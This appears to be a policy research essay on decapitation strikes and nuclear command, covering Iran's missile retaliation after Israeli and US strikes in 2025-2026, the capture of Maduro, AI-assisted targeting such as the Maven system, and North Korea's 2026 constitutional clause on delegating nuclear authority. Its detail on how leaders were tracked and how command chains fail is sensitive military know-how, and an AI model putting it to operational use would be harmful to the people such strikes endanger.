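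The effects of losing commanders and losing launchers are hard to separate, because the same strikes damaged both command and launchers. The bomb that killed Hajizadeh's staff also destroyed equipment they would have used to send orders. A large salvo depends on central control, since missiles from many bases must arrive together to overwhelm the defences. The loss of commanders could therefore have made the salvo both smaller and later, as could blocked tunnels.

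Iran's heaviest night of fire in the war was the first. This is rough evidence that a lack of commanders was not the main problem, because if it had been, the rate of fire should have recovered once their successors had settled in. On 17 June the Israeli military estimated that it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers and 35% to 40% of its ballistic missiles (Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition*). By 24 June it thought only 100 launchers were left, which was close to JINSA's own prediction (*Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, 2025).

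Over the twelve days, Iran fired between 574 and 631 missiles in 22 waves, according to Israeli sources cited by Al Jazeera. It had intended to fire more than that in the opening salvo alone. Launcher losses probably explain most of this shortfall, though the initial delay was probably due more to disrupted command and Khamenei's caution than to launcher losses. This division is tentative because Iran also seems to have saved some of its best missiles for later, and Israel kept killing its commanders.

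### Replacing the dead

Khamenei had named successors to Bagheri, Salami and Rashid by mid-afternoon in Tehran, about 12 hours after the attack began and before Iran fired its first ballistic missile. He took longer to announce a new head of the aerospace force, and Parry, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) reported the next day in *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* that he had chosen Hajizadeh's deputy, Majid Mousavi. The missile force therefore fired its first salvos before Iran had publicly named its new commander. Presumably Mousavi or another surviving officer was already in charge.

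A senior Iranian official told The National (2025) that the deaths were "not without effect" but that replacements had started work in less than 24 hours. Only the top posts were filled that quickly. Long War Journal's *Israeli airstrikes eliminate senior Iranian military officials* (2025) found no successors to the dead drone and air-defence commanders, and Iran International reported that key posts were still empty more than 40 days after the war. Israel also killed Ali Shadmani, Rashid's replacement, four days after he took over. The New York Times counted at least 30 senior commanders killed in the war.

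Khamenei made the main appointments and ordered the missile attack. The Guards' spokesman credited him with a "direct and central role" in reorganising the command, though officials would praise him in any case. Iran recovered quickly partly because Israel had not killed Khamenei, the only person with undisputed authority to appoint commanders and order the attack.

On 16 June Israel attacked Iran's political leadership. President Pezeshkian, the speaker of parliament, the head of the judiciary and several ministers and commanders were meeting in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in Tehran. They had arrived in separate cars and without phones, but a guard had brought a phone, and Israeli aircraft dropped six bombs on the entrances and exits. Nobody inside died. The power failed, debris filled the room, and Pezeshkian dug a way out with his hands, according to three Iranian officials.

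### What Iran changed before February 2026

Khamenei began preparing for his own death during the war, naming three clerics who might succeed him as supreme leader. Three Iranian officials told the New York Times reporter Farnaz Fassihi that he had also picked replacements down the military chain of command in case Israel killed more of his officers. He had stopped using electronic communications and spoke to commanders mostly through a trusted aide (Fassihi, in *Sheltering in a bunker, Iran's supreme leader names potential successors*).

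By February 2026 Khamenei had expanded these arrangements, naming successors across four tiers and handing most of his authority to Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, according to Samaa TV's *Iran hands sweeping powers to Larijani amid war preparations*. Parliament's speaker, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, might take command of the armed forces in a war. Annahar's *Iran's supreme leader's inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios* (2026) described similar preparations six days before Khamenei was killed. Both outlets were summarising The New York Times, so they are not independent sources.

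These steps are examples of devolution. Evidence that Khamenei gave subordinates authority to act without him is less complete. Iran International reported in June 2025 that he had empowered the Guards' high command to make critical decisions if he died, though he had issued no formal decree. Alfoneh writes that Khamenei, before his death, authorised and publicly announced attacks across the region in response to an American and Israeli attack. Araghchi said in March 2026 that some units were acting on earlier instructions. He did not say when they had received them, and the underlying doctrine of mosaic defence, under which regional units fight on when cut off, dates from 2005 (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

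The main evidence that Iran adopted faster launch procedures is Araghchi's statement that its response in 2026 came "even faster". He may be right about the speed, but he did not describe a new procedure. Iran could have responded sooner simply because it expected the attack and had missiles in place. Before June 2025, it had tried keeping some missiles in canisters at firing positions. Israel destroyed those sites early in the June war, but Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle predicted that Iran would do more of this.

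None of the reported changes automated the decision to launch. Iran banned its leaders' bodyguards from carrying mobile phones, gave them walkie-talkies instead, and arrested dozens of suspected spies, some of them senior officials. Giustozzi, who studied Iran's recovery through interviews with members of the Guards, concluded that it would continue to focus on its missile programme.

### What carries over to a nuclear-armed state

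Israel could plan this attack knowing that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed leader may conclude that his own arsenal would deter such an attack. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, told ProPublica that, for this reason, the war might make Iran more eager to build a bomb.

Israel's strikes in June 2025 killed Iran's commanders but not its leader, so they are a limited guide to what would happen if a leader died. The equivalent in North Korea would be an attack that killed Kim's generals and spared Kim. He could still appoint new generals and order a launch, so he would not need the third clause of his 2022 law.

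Israel's strikes suggest that killing commanders is an unreliable way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Israel achieved almost complete surprise and killed most of the leadership of Iran's missile force, but Iran still fired about 200 missiles within a day and a half. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had failed to intercept at least 10 that were heading for populated areas. These carried conventional warheads and killed a few people, but ten nuclear warheads could have killed hundreds of thousands.

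A nuclear-armed leader would still worry about the 16 to 18 hours that passed before Iran fired its first missiles. North Korea probably stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and an attacker could use that time to hunt for both. Automation would do little about the physical causes of the delay, because a machine that sends a launch order immediately still can't clear a blocked tunnel or replace a burnt-out launcher. More mobile launchers, or submarines that an enemy can't find, would help whether a machine or a person gave the order.

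Automation would have removed the time Khamenei spent deliberating, which may not have been an improvement. A system designed to launch when it lost contact with military headquarters might have fired while he and his advisers were still discussing whether to risk a war with the United States. Perimeter would probably not have launched, because its sensors would have detected no nuclear explosions.

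If Israel did summon Iran's commanders with a forged message, any arrangement that relies on messages is vulnerable to the same trick. For example, an enemy who could fake signals on Perimeter's line to the General Staff might stop a launch by making the leadership appear to have survived. People can be fooled too, as Hajizadeh's staff may have been, but officers can at least telephone someone else to check.

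The bunker attack of 16 June left Iran's president and many of its senior officials alive but trapped in the dark for a time. A successor or a machine waiting for word from them might have concluded that they were dead. If Iran had had nuclear weapons, either could have started a nuclear war while the leaders were still digging themselves out.

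## The capture of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei, early 2026

In early January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in his capital. On 28 February, eight months after the war of June 2025, the United States and Israel started a second war with Iran and killed Khamenei in its opening minutes. Venezuela did not retaliate, but Iran did. It had about 2,000 ballistic missiles and had prepared its forces to fight on without Khamenei, and its response is the best recent evidence of how a large missile force behaves after the country's leader is killed.

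### The raid on Caracas

President Trump ordered the raid at 22:46 Washington time on 2 January. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the raid the next day at a press conference recorded in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases on land and at sea. Helicopters flew the assault force in 100 feet above the water while other aircraft attacked Venezuela's air defences. The force reached Maduro's compound at 02:01 Caracas time and was back over the sea with Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, two and a half hours later.

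American intelligence agencies had spent months learning where Maduro lived, how he travelled and what he ate. They also knew the names of his pets, according to Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and 'overwhelming force'* (2026). The troops were ready by early December but waited about a month, partly for better weather, so the agencies had to keep tracking him. Lawfare reports that a cyber operation caused a blackout during the raid. Trump said Maduro reached the steel door of a safe room but could not close it.

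Caine said the raid remained a complete surprise until the helicopters had nearly reached the city, while Trump said the defenders "knew we were coming" and were in position. Both could be right, because Maduro could tell from the American warships offshore that an attack was likely, but he did not know which night it would come. He was captured despite having guards and a safe room. No Americans died, and Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people were killed, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

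A rule that released nuclear weapons on a leader's death would not have covered Maduro's capture, because he was alive throughout. His captors could also have pressed him to order his forces to stand down. To guard against this, a nuclear-armed state would have to cancel its leader's authority as soon as an enemy captured him, and someone would have to be sure enough that he had been captured to do it.

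Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Trump said she had told Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, "We'll do whatever you need", though this is only Trump's account of a private conversation. He also warned Venezuela's other leaders that they could meet the same fate as Maduro. Devolution had preserved a government, but Rodríguez faced the same danger as Maduro had, and Venezuela had no good way to retaliate against the United States. A successor with nuclear weapons might behave differently, though an attacker could easily persuade itself that they would not.

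### The strikes on Tehran

The CIA had tracked Iran's leaders for months before the February attack and shared what it learned with Israel. Fortune (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, reports that the United States and Israel adjusted the timing of the strikes partly because of this information. Senior officials were due to meet at Khamenei's compound in Tehran on the morning of 28 February.

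Long-range missiles hit the compound at about 09:40, two hours and five minutes after the jets took off, according to The Nightly's *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*. The officials were in one building and Khamenei was in another nearby. He had a deep bunker at the compound but was above ground. Iran had been preparing for war, yet an Israeli defence official quoted in The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026) said the attack achieved "tactical surprise". Striking in daylight may have contributed to the surprise, since Israel's attack in June had come at night.

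An air strike on a meeting of the defence council killed four of the most important men in Iran's military. Michigan Public's *Iran fires missiles at Israel and Gulf states* lists Abdolrahim Mousavi, chief of the General Staff; Aziz Nasirzadeh, the defence minister; Mohammad Pakpour, who had led the Revolutionary Guards since June; and Ali Shamkhani, a security adviser to Khamenei. The Institute for the Study of War also lists the head of Khamenei's military office and the intelligence chief of Iran's wartime headquarters among the dead, and cites a CBS report that at least 40 leaders died in all. Several of Khamenei's relatives also died. A local governor said a strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 115 people, and the American military said it was looking into the strike.

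The attack was much larger than the one in June. An American official counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, and by the end of the second day the United States and Israel had hit more than 2,000 targets. American forces concentrated on missiles and launchers, while Israel attacked the missile programme and the leadership.

Iran did not confirm Khamenei's death until about 19 hours after the strike, and for much of that time its officials insisted he was alive. An officer ordered to retaliate once the government confirmed the leader's death would have spent the first day of the war waiting.

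The Institute for the Study of War wrote that evening that it was unclear who was ruling Iran. The country had lost the man with the final say, but several people with real authority remained. Under the constitution, the supreme leader's powers passed to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior jurist, which was at work the next day. Ali Larijani and Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, whom Khamenei had chosen in advance to run the country and its forces, also survived the first day, though Israel killed Larijani on 17 March. The attackers had also targeted Khamenei's son Mojtaba, but he survived, and a clerical assembly chose him as supreme leader on 8 March.

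### AI in finding leaders and choosing targets

Israel found Khamenei by watching the people around him, much as it had found his commanders in June. The Financial Times reported that Israel was monitoring nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. According to Lawfare's summary, one camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park at the compound.

Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* recounts from the same report that the Israeli military used algorithms to build "pattern-of-life" models of the most important bodyguards. These models describe where a person usually goes, when and with whom. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to track Khamenei* says that artificial intelligence helped to analyse the data. On the day of the strike, the cameras and Iran's hacked mobile phone networks confirmed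 that the meeting was going ahead, and the CIA also had human intelligence on Khamenei.

Israel seems to have used AI to help it learn the routines of Khamenei's circle, and live surveillance and probably an informant to locate him that morning. This is an inference from anonymous sources, and intelligence services have good reason to exaggerate the role of their technology to protect their informants.

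There is less evidence about AI in the strikes of June 2025, and Israel's AI platform for finding leaders was reportedly new in 2026.

The evidence on the Maduro raid is also thin. Two sources told Axios that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the operation as well as in preparing for it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and could have done the same during the months spent studying Maduro, but that does not mean Claude located him.

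More is known about American targeting in Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, which Palantir built. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around possible targets. An analyst checks the label. The software then compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user picks one and orders the attack. Claude was built into the system, where models of its kind can answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

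The system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority, according to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that commanders still made the final decisions, as reported in Ground News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in war against Iran*.

CSIS says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. CSIS's best evidence that Maven speeds up targeting comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using it matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It is harder to judge how much of the first day's total was due to Maven, because the United States and Israel had planned the campaign for months and presumably chose many of the targets before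 the war, when speed mattered less. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, also treats the campaign's scale and pace as what was new, since the Pentagon began bringing AI into this work nearly a decade ago.

The American strikes fell mainly on missiles and launchers, so Maven probably did more to find Iran's weapons than to find Khamenei. For a state worried about its ability to retaliate, losing its launchers may be a worse threat than losing its leader, because standing orders to retaliate are useless without launchers.

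### Mosaic defence

Mosaic defence lets Iran's regional units fight on when cut off. The Revolutionary Guards announced the doctrine in 2005 under General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later commanded the whole force, after watching Iraq's army collapse during the American invasion of 2003. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) says the doctrine led the Guards to reorganise into 31 separate commands. Each has its own intelligence, weapons and command system, and can call up the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* describes them as cells that could function alone if an enemy destroyed the others.

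Iran designed this doctrine for a war on its own soil. *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) says it takes full effect only against a land invasion, when local units would attack the invader's supply lines. Kasra Aarabi, who researches the Guards at the American policy group United Against Nuclear Iran, says another aim was to keep the regime's authority intact in each province. Neither aim explains who may fire a ballistic missile at Tel Aviv. Those missiles belong to the Guards' aerospace force, and a provincial commander with militiamen and rifles does not need authority over them to achieve either aim.

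Before the February attack, the Guards had expected to lose their leaders and had delegated authority far down the ranks, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Mid-ranking officers could attack neighbouring states. The deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik, said that each figure in the command structure had named replacements across three ranks. Ahmad Vahidi took over the Guards after Pakpour's death, and a security official said he attended every high-ranking meeting.

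Iran therefore had both devolution and pre-delegation. Foreign minister Araghchi described pre-delegation on 1 March, when he told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance". Some units may also have had fixed target lists, which would be closer to a pre-set order, but Araghchi did not mention any.

In these accounts, deputies replaced dead commanders, and officers who had lost contact with Tehran followed standing orders. No known account describes a machine that fired missiles because Khamenei had died or because headquarters had gone silent. AI's reported role in the war was helping the attackers find their targets.

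Iran already had the doctrine in June 2025, when its missile force took most of a day to respond. Carvalho and Rego think the difference arose partly because the June attack surprised Iran, whereas the American build-up before February gave it time to plan. They also cite sanctions and the protests of late 2025, though it is less clear how these would have changed the way missile units took orders. If warning made the difference, this kind of pre-delegation has a serious gap, because a leader who dies without warning, before loosening his control, leaves his officers with only their peacetime authority.

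### What Iran fired in the first two days

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar immediately after the first strikes, according to Michigan Public. In June 2025 it had taken 16 to 18 hours to fire its first missiles. Tehran was still denying that Khamenei was dead, so the officers who fired did not wait for official confirmation.

Estimates of what they fired at Israel differ considerably. The Institute for the Study of War took its figures from Israeli warnings to civilians, an Israeli military correspondent and a Lebanon-based social media account. The Jerusalem Post relied partly on the number of sirens and explosions, because the Israeli military had not confirmed a missile count.

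| | Institute for the Study of War | The Jerusalem Post |
|---|---|---|
| Salvos at Israel, 28 February | At least 20 | About 10 |
| Missiles in each | 2 to 4 | Usually about a dozen, at most a couple of dozen |
| Missiles fired, 28 February | 170, at Israel and American bases together | About 150, at Israel alone |
| Fire at Israel, 1 March | 4 salvos | The heaviest of the war so far, comparable to the worst of June 2025 |

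Both sources describe small salvos on the first day, which are easier to stop than large ones. One explanation is that isolated units were firing whenever they could, with nobody coordinating their missiles to arrive together. The Institute for the Study of War noted that a drone that reached Israel did not seem timed to arrive with any missiles. Opposition media also reported trouble passing on orders, and said some commanders had stopped going to their bases for fear of air strikes.

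A shortage of launchers would also have produced small salvos. Israel estimated that Iran had only about 100 left at the end of the June war, and the new attack destroyed more. The launch numbers fit both this explanation and isolation, because a lone unit with four launchers would fire as many missiles as a well-run force with only four launchers left.

Iran was also attacking many more places than in June. By the end of 1 March the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain said they had intercepted 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones between them. Iran's forces were not paralysed if they could fire more than 1,200 weapons at three small states in two days. The Gulf figures also cast doubt on the Institute for the Study of War's view that the retaliation was weakening by the second day. If Iran fired only 170 missiles on the first day, and at least 40 of those went to Israel, then at least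 177 of the missiles that the Gulf states intercepted must have come on the second day.

It based that judgement on Israel, where it counted four salvos on 1 March, down from at least 20 the day before. But four large salvos can contain more missiles than 20 small ones, which would help to reconcile its count with The Jerusalem Post's report of unusually heavy fire early on 1 March.

The newspaper said the heavier fire began a couple of hours after Tehran admitted Khamenei's death, and suggested that Iran had needed the time to coordinate its response. If so, somebody was directing many units together within a day of the attack, and scattered officers could fire small salvos on their own but a large one had to wait until a new centre of command was working. These inferences rest on one newspaper's impression of a confused morning.

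Khamenei's death seems to have disrupted the coordination of Iran's missile fire more than it reduced the volume. In June, when he was still alive, Iran had fired about 200 missiles by the morning after the attack. The first-day estimates for February are only a little lower, and Iran started firing much sooner. It was still firing on 9 March, though more slowly, according to The Soufan Center.

On the first day, at least two missiles hit Israeli cities. One killed a person in Tel Aviv, and another hit Bnei Brak. As in June, even this poorly coordinated fire would have been devastating if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

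### The strike on Oman

On 1 March two Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. Oman had long carried messages between Iran and the West, and the war had not reached it before (Gambrell, Lidman and colleagues, 2026, *Iran will pick a new supreme leader in 'one or two days'*). Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice". According to The Soufan Center, he blamed it on autonomous units that the government could not reach directly.

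The foreign minister's explanation is plausible, but he needed Oman as a mediator, so he would have called the attack a mistake even if it was deliberate. Iran also struck two ports in the United Arab Emirates around the same time, so an officer could have picked Duqm from a list of ports that his superiors had approved as targets.

Later attacks are just as hard to interpret. Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO, on 4 March. Aarabi thought increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf might mean that the command structure was starting to break down. Reuters cautioned that the attacks might instead be deliberate, meant to show the world the consequences of attacking Iran.

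If Araghchi was telling the truth, Iranian officers acting on orders written in advance attacked Oman, a country that was not fighting Iran, and their government learned of it too late to intervene. Lyndon Johnson's advisers saw the same danger, on a larger scale, in the American "Furtherance" instructions. Because the Oman strike involved only two drones, Iran could try to repair the damage with a phone call.

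The incident also undercuts Araghchi's claim the same day that mosaic defence "enables us to decide when—and how—war will end". Mosaic defence may well have let Iran keep fighting without Khamenei, but a government that cannot reach its units to spare a friendly port might not be able to reach them to announce a ceasefire.

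## North Korea's 2026 constitution and the reports of an automatic strike

On 9 May 2026, ten weeks after Khamenei's death, news outlets in several countries reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim Jong Un. The constitution contains no such requirement. It allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to other officials. The reports quoted a sentence about an automatic strike from the September 2022 law.

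North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, revised the constitution at a session that opened on 22 March. The government did not publish the new text, so outsiders first read it in early May, when South Korea's unification ministry released a copy. Early coverage, such as *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution* (Connor, 2026), focused on the removal of reunification as a national goal. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's revised constitution defines territory, drops reunification references* (2026) covered the nuclear clause in one sentence, which said that Kim now had command of the nuclear forces, "including the power to delegate that authority".

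### What Article 89 allows

Article 89 makes Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, supreme commander of the armed forces and gives him command of the nuclear forces. In North Korea Leadership Watch's English translation, *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the chairman "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to a state nuclear command body. The 2023 version put all the armed forces under him without mentioning nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the two versions and identifies the new one as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command.

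The command body is presumably the organisation that the 2022 law set up to assist Kim, who appoints its members. Article 89 would let it act in his place.

Under Article 89, Kim "may" delegate his authority, but he has to do so while he is alive, and the article sets no conditions or deadline. If he has already delegated it in secret, North Korea has a form of pre-delegation. If he is waiting for a crisis and a missile kills him first, the article gives nobody the authority to retaliate.

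The constitution also does little to provide for devolution. In the same translation, none of the articles on Kim's office names anyone to take over if he dies. Only the Assembly can elect a chairman, and a valid session needs two-thirds of its 687 deputies, or 458 people, who would be hard to gather during a bombardment. Party leaders would probably pick a successor themselves and ask the Assembly to approve him later, but in the first hours officers in a missile unit would not know who he was. Iran's constitution, by contrast, passed Khamenei's powers to a council that was at work the day after he died.

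Taken literally, Article 89 makes retaliation less automatic than the 2022 law, which calls for an immediate strike. Officials with delegated authority to use nuclear weapons are normally also free to wait, ask for more information, or decide that retaliation would only get the rest of the country killed. But the article might only give legal cover to officials who would pass on Kim's pre-set order anyway.

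### How reporters merged two documents

The press reports combined the compulsory strike in the 2022 law with the higher status of the constitution:

| | Nuclear law, 2022 (Article 3) | Constitution, 2026 (Article 89) | Press reports, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off a strike | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Nothing specified | Kim's assassination |
| Who decides | Kim, in advance | Kim, or the command body if he delegates | Nobody, once Kim is dead |
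| Is the strike compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |

The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026), an agency story in a Pakistani newspaper, confuses North Korea's constitution with its nuclear policy law. It opens by announcing a change to the constitution, but attributes the crucial sentence it quotes to "the revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law". The law is a separate document, and Article 3 of the constitution defines who is a citizen.

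The sentence was nearly four years old. Both the May version and the official English text of 2022, which The Business Standard printed at the time, contain the words "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The condition is worded slightly differently, with the command system in danger "owing to an attack by hostile forces" in 2022 and "by hostile forces' attacks" in 2026. Two translations of the same Korean sentence could easily differ that much. The May version also leaves out the 2022 law's reference to an "operation plan decided in advance", which is the best clue that people would carry out the strike.

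Other outlets further blurred the distinction between the constitution and the law. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) credited the story to The Telegraph and omitted the law's name, so the sentence appeared to come from the constitution. *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) distinguished the two documents in its text but not in its headline. It summarised the Korea JoongAng Daily, which had reasonably read the constitution and the law together because both concern the same command body. It is not clear which outlet merged them first.

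The word "revised" is the only sign that North Korea amended the law in 2026, and it probably refers to the 2022 law's replacement of the 2013 law. The Business Standard's report called the 2022 law "updated" when it passed. Specialists who wrote after the May reports did not mention a new amendment, and in July 2026 Yong-sup Han still attributed automatic nuclear use to the 2022 law. North Korea could have amended the law in secret, as it kept its constitution from foreign readers for months. But the supposedly revised sentence is so close to the old one that it is hard to see what an amendment would have changed.

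### What South Korean intelligence told lawmakers

The News International reported that South Korea's National Intelligence Service had revealed the change in a briefing on 7 May, and that the new text set out procedures for retaliation if Kim died or could not command. The unification ministry had already released the constitution, so its wording was public before the briefing.

The agency briefed parliament's intelligence committee behind closed doors. Two members, Park Sun-won of the ruling party and Lee Sung-kwon of the opposition, described the briefing afterwards. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, the agency said the constitution had removed various checks on Kim, strengthened his one-man rule and given him authority over the use of nuclear weapons. It also thought North Korea had become less hostile to the South, at least on paper. The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down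 hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026) quotes the agency's view that Pyongyang wanted to "maintain the status quo and manage the situation".

Neither account mentions an automatic strike. The agency may have told the committee more than the two lawmakers repeated. But if it had told them that the constitution now made Kim's death a trigger for nuclear war, they would hardly have spoken afterward of reduced hostility.

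A translation problem may have added to the confusion. The Asia Business Daily's English version says the agency reported that nuclear authority "has been delegated to the Chairman", meaning that the constitution gave it to Kim. Article 89 also lets Kim delegate it to others. A reporter working quickly from both could confuse who was receiving the authority.

### Has the chain of command changed?

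38 North considers it highly probable that North Korea's launch procedures have not changed. In its view, Article 89 publicises wartime plans that have existed for years, including plans to pass launch authority down if an enemy attacked the leadership. This is plausible, since a government that feared decapitation in 2016 would be unlikely to wait ten years to plan for it. But 38 North relies partly on a reading of the 2022 law that the law's wording does not support, and nobody outside North Korea has seen the plans.

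The Institute for the Study of War sees the option to delegate as a preliminary step towards decentralised command. It notes that North Korea has been spreading its nuclear weapons across more kinds of launcher, many of them mobile. Launchers hidden in remote areas are harder to destroy, but their crews may lose contact with the capital and would then need another source of authority to fire. The institute calls the option to delegate necessary but not enough to solve this problem, and it doubts that anyone can tell whether Kim would use it.

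The institute's main text overstates the clause by using "should", which would amount to an instruction to Kim to delegate. Its own table of the constitutional changes uses "may", as does North Korea Leadership Watch. That wording leaves Kim free never to delegate.

A bigger problem with calling this decentralisation is that Article 89 lets Kim delegate to one national body, not to the commanders of missile units. A launch crew in the mountains whose communications cable had been cut would still be waiting for an order from the centre, only from a different office. Iran, by contrast, had delegated to mid-ranking officers.

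A strike that kills Kim could also kill the members of a central command body. They are supposed to assist him, so they would probably be near him in a crisis. Israel has twice killed groups of Iranian commanders who had gathered in one place. If Kim wants the command body to outlive him, he will have to keep at least some of its members elsewhere.

Cha and Han (2026), in *Implication of North Korea's New Constitution*, come closest to the news reports of an automatic strike. They regard Article 89 as an extension of the 2022 law and the "nuclear trigger" system, and write that both were meant to enable automatic retaliation after an attack on the leadership. That description fits the law's wording better than the trigger, which North Korea is known to have rehearsed only with its leadership alive and in contact.

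The same two analysts stress that the constitution gives Kim exclusive command. Han Ki-bum, a former deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, told DW that it enshrined Kim's "exclusive right to use nuclear weapons". The power to delegate is consistent with this, because only Kim can exercise it and he chooses who receives launch authority. The other amendments make his position more secure. According to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim’s Rule* (2026), the Assembly has lost its power to recall him, and he can now veto its laws and remove its deputies. No official could therefore claim a legal right to overrule him, although a general with launch authority could still threaten him.

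The published evidence suggests only that Kim wanted the constitution to record his power to delegate, which he may have had all along. It is unknown whether he has used it.

### Did Khamenei's death prompt the clause?

In the agency story, Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, was certain what had prompted the changes: "Iran was the wake-up call." He thought the speed with which the United States and Israel had killed most of Iran's leaders must have terrified Pyongyang. According to Bulin's summary, the Korea JoongAng Daily also described the changes as a probable response to Maduro's capture and Khamenei's death.

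The dates are consistent with this explanation. Maduro was captured eleven weeks before the Assembly met, and Khamenei died on 28 February, 22 days before the session. Even the shorter interval left ample time to add one sentence to the constitution.

But the Assembly may not have added the sentence in March. 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026) explains that the text released in May appears to combine three rounds of amendments, from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. Other parts go back to revisions in 2021 and 2023. The nuclear lines of Article 89 do not appear in the September 2023 constitution, so they must have been added later. They could be a response to Khamenei's death or predate it by more than a year.

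October 2024 is a plausible date, though there is no direct evidence for it either. South Korea had just opened its Strategic Command, and Israel had killed Nasrallah a few days before that.

North Korean state media gave few details of any of the three rounds. In October 2024 they reported that the constitution now defined South Korea as "a completely hostile state", but the text released in 2026 does not contain that phrase. Either the Assembly later removed it or the original report was wrong.

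Even if the nuclear lines date from March, Kim may have settled on them earlier. The Assembly usually approves what the ruling party has already decided, and the party's first congress in five years had ended by 26 February, when Khamenei was still alive. 38 North argues that the revised constitution probably follows the congress's directives. Kim could have altered it in the three weeks after the congress, but the document would already have been well advanced.

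Lankov's remark also depends on the mistaken report. He said that the automatic strike "may have been policy before" but had gained emphasis now that it was in the constitution. His view that Kim is frightened could still be right, but it is weak evidence of why Article 89 exists.

Those who examined the clause more closely focused on South Korea. The Institute for the Study of War linked it to South Korea's Kill Chain and KMPR plans. Although it is about the Iran war, 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces* traces North Korea's talk of automatic retaliation mainly to threats that Seoul has made since at least 2016. On present evidence, events in Iran and Venezuela probably strengthened a fear that South Korea had already created, and may not have influenced the constitution's wording at all.

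### How frightened is Kim?

Ryu Hyun-woo, a North Korean diplomat who handled Middle Eastern affairs before defecting in 2019, thinks Kim felt fear and then relief at the news of Khamenei's death. In an interview with Daily NK, he put the likelihood of an American operation to kill Kim at "close to zero". Washington could hope for a friendlier government in Iran, he argued, but North Korea has no opposition and no second-in-command. Killing Kim would set off a struggle for power and send millions of refugees across the borders, which neither the United States nor China wants. Ryu also said that North Korea has treaties with China and Russia that provide for help in a war, while Iran had no equivalent.

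Moon (2026), a South Korean scholar and former presidential adviser, agrees in *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula* that North Korea is unlikely to be attacked next. He adds that the war in Iran has overstretched American forces, that Trump gets on with Kim, and that President Lee would oppose an attack. Most importantly, North Korea can already hit American bases in South Korea and Japan with nuclear weapons.

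Analysts in Seoul were less reassuring in the first week of the war. Jung interviewed several of them on 5 March for *After Iran strikes, N. Korea sees decapitation threat as ‘much more real’*. Go Myong-hyun, of a state-funded security institute, said that the operations had turned a theoretical American threat into a demonstrated one. Cha Du-hyeogn expected North Korea's elite to draw two conflicting lessons: that giving up nuclear weapons would be fatal, and that "even with nuclear weapons, you can still be taken out". The second lesson goes beyond the evidence, since neither Iran nor Venezuela had nuclear weapons, but a frightened leader might still draw it.

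The same experts thought that Kim had learned not to count on China and Russia, which gave Iran and Venezuela only diplomatic support. This weakens Ryu's argument from the treaties but does not defeat it, because China fought for North Korea in the 1950s, shares a border with it, and never promised to defend Iran.

Ryu claims that the lack of a successor protects Kim. Benjamin Young, who teaches intelligence studies at Fayetteville State University, sees it as a weakness. In the Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War*, he contrasts North Korea with Iran, where clerics, the Revolutionary Guards, the regular army and the security services each had their own standing and could carry on without Khamenei. In North Korea, all power comes from the party, and within the party from Kim. Young doubts that Kim's teenage daughter has the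 experience or the supporters to hold the regime together.

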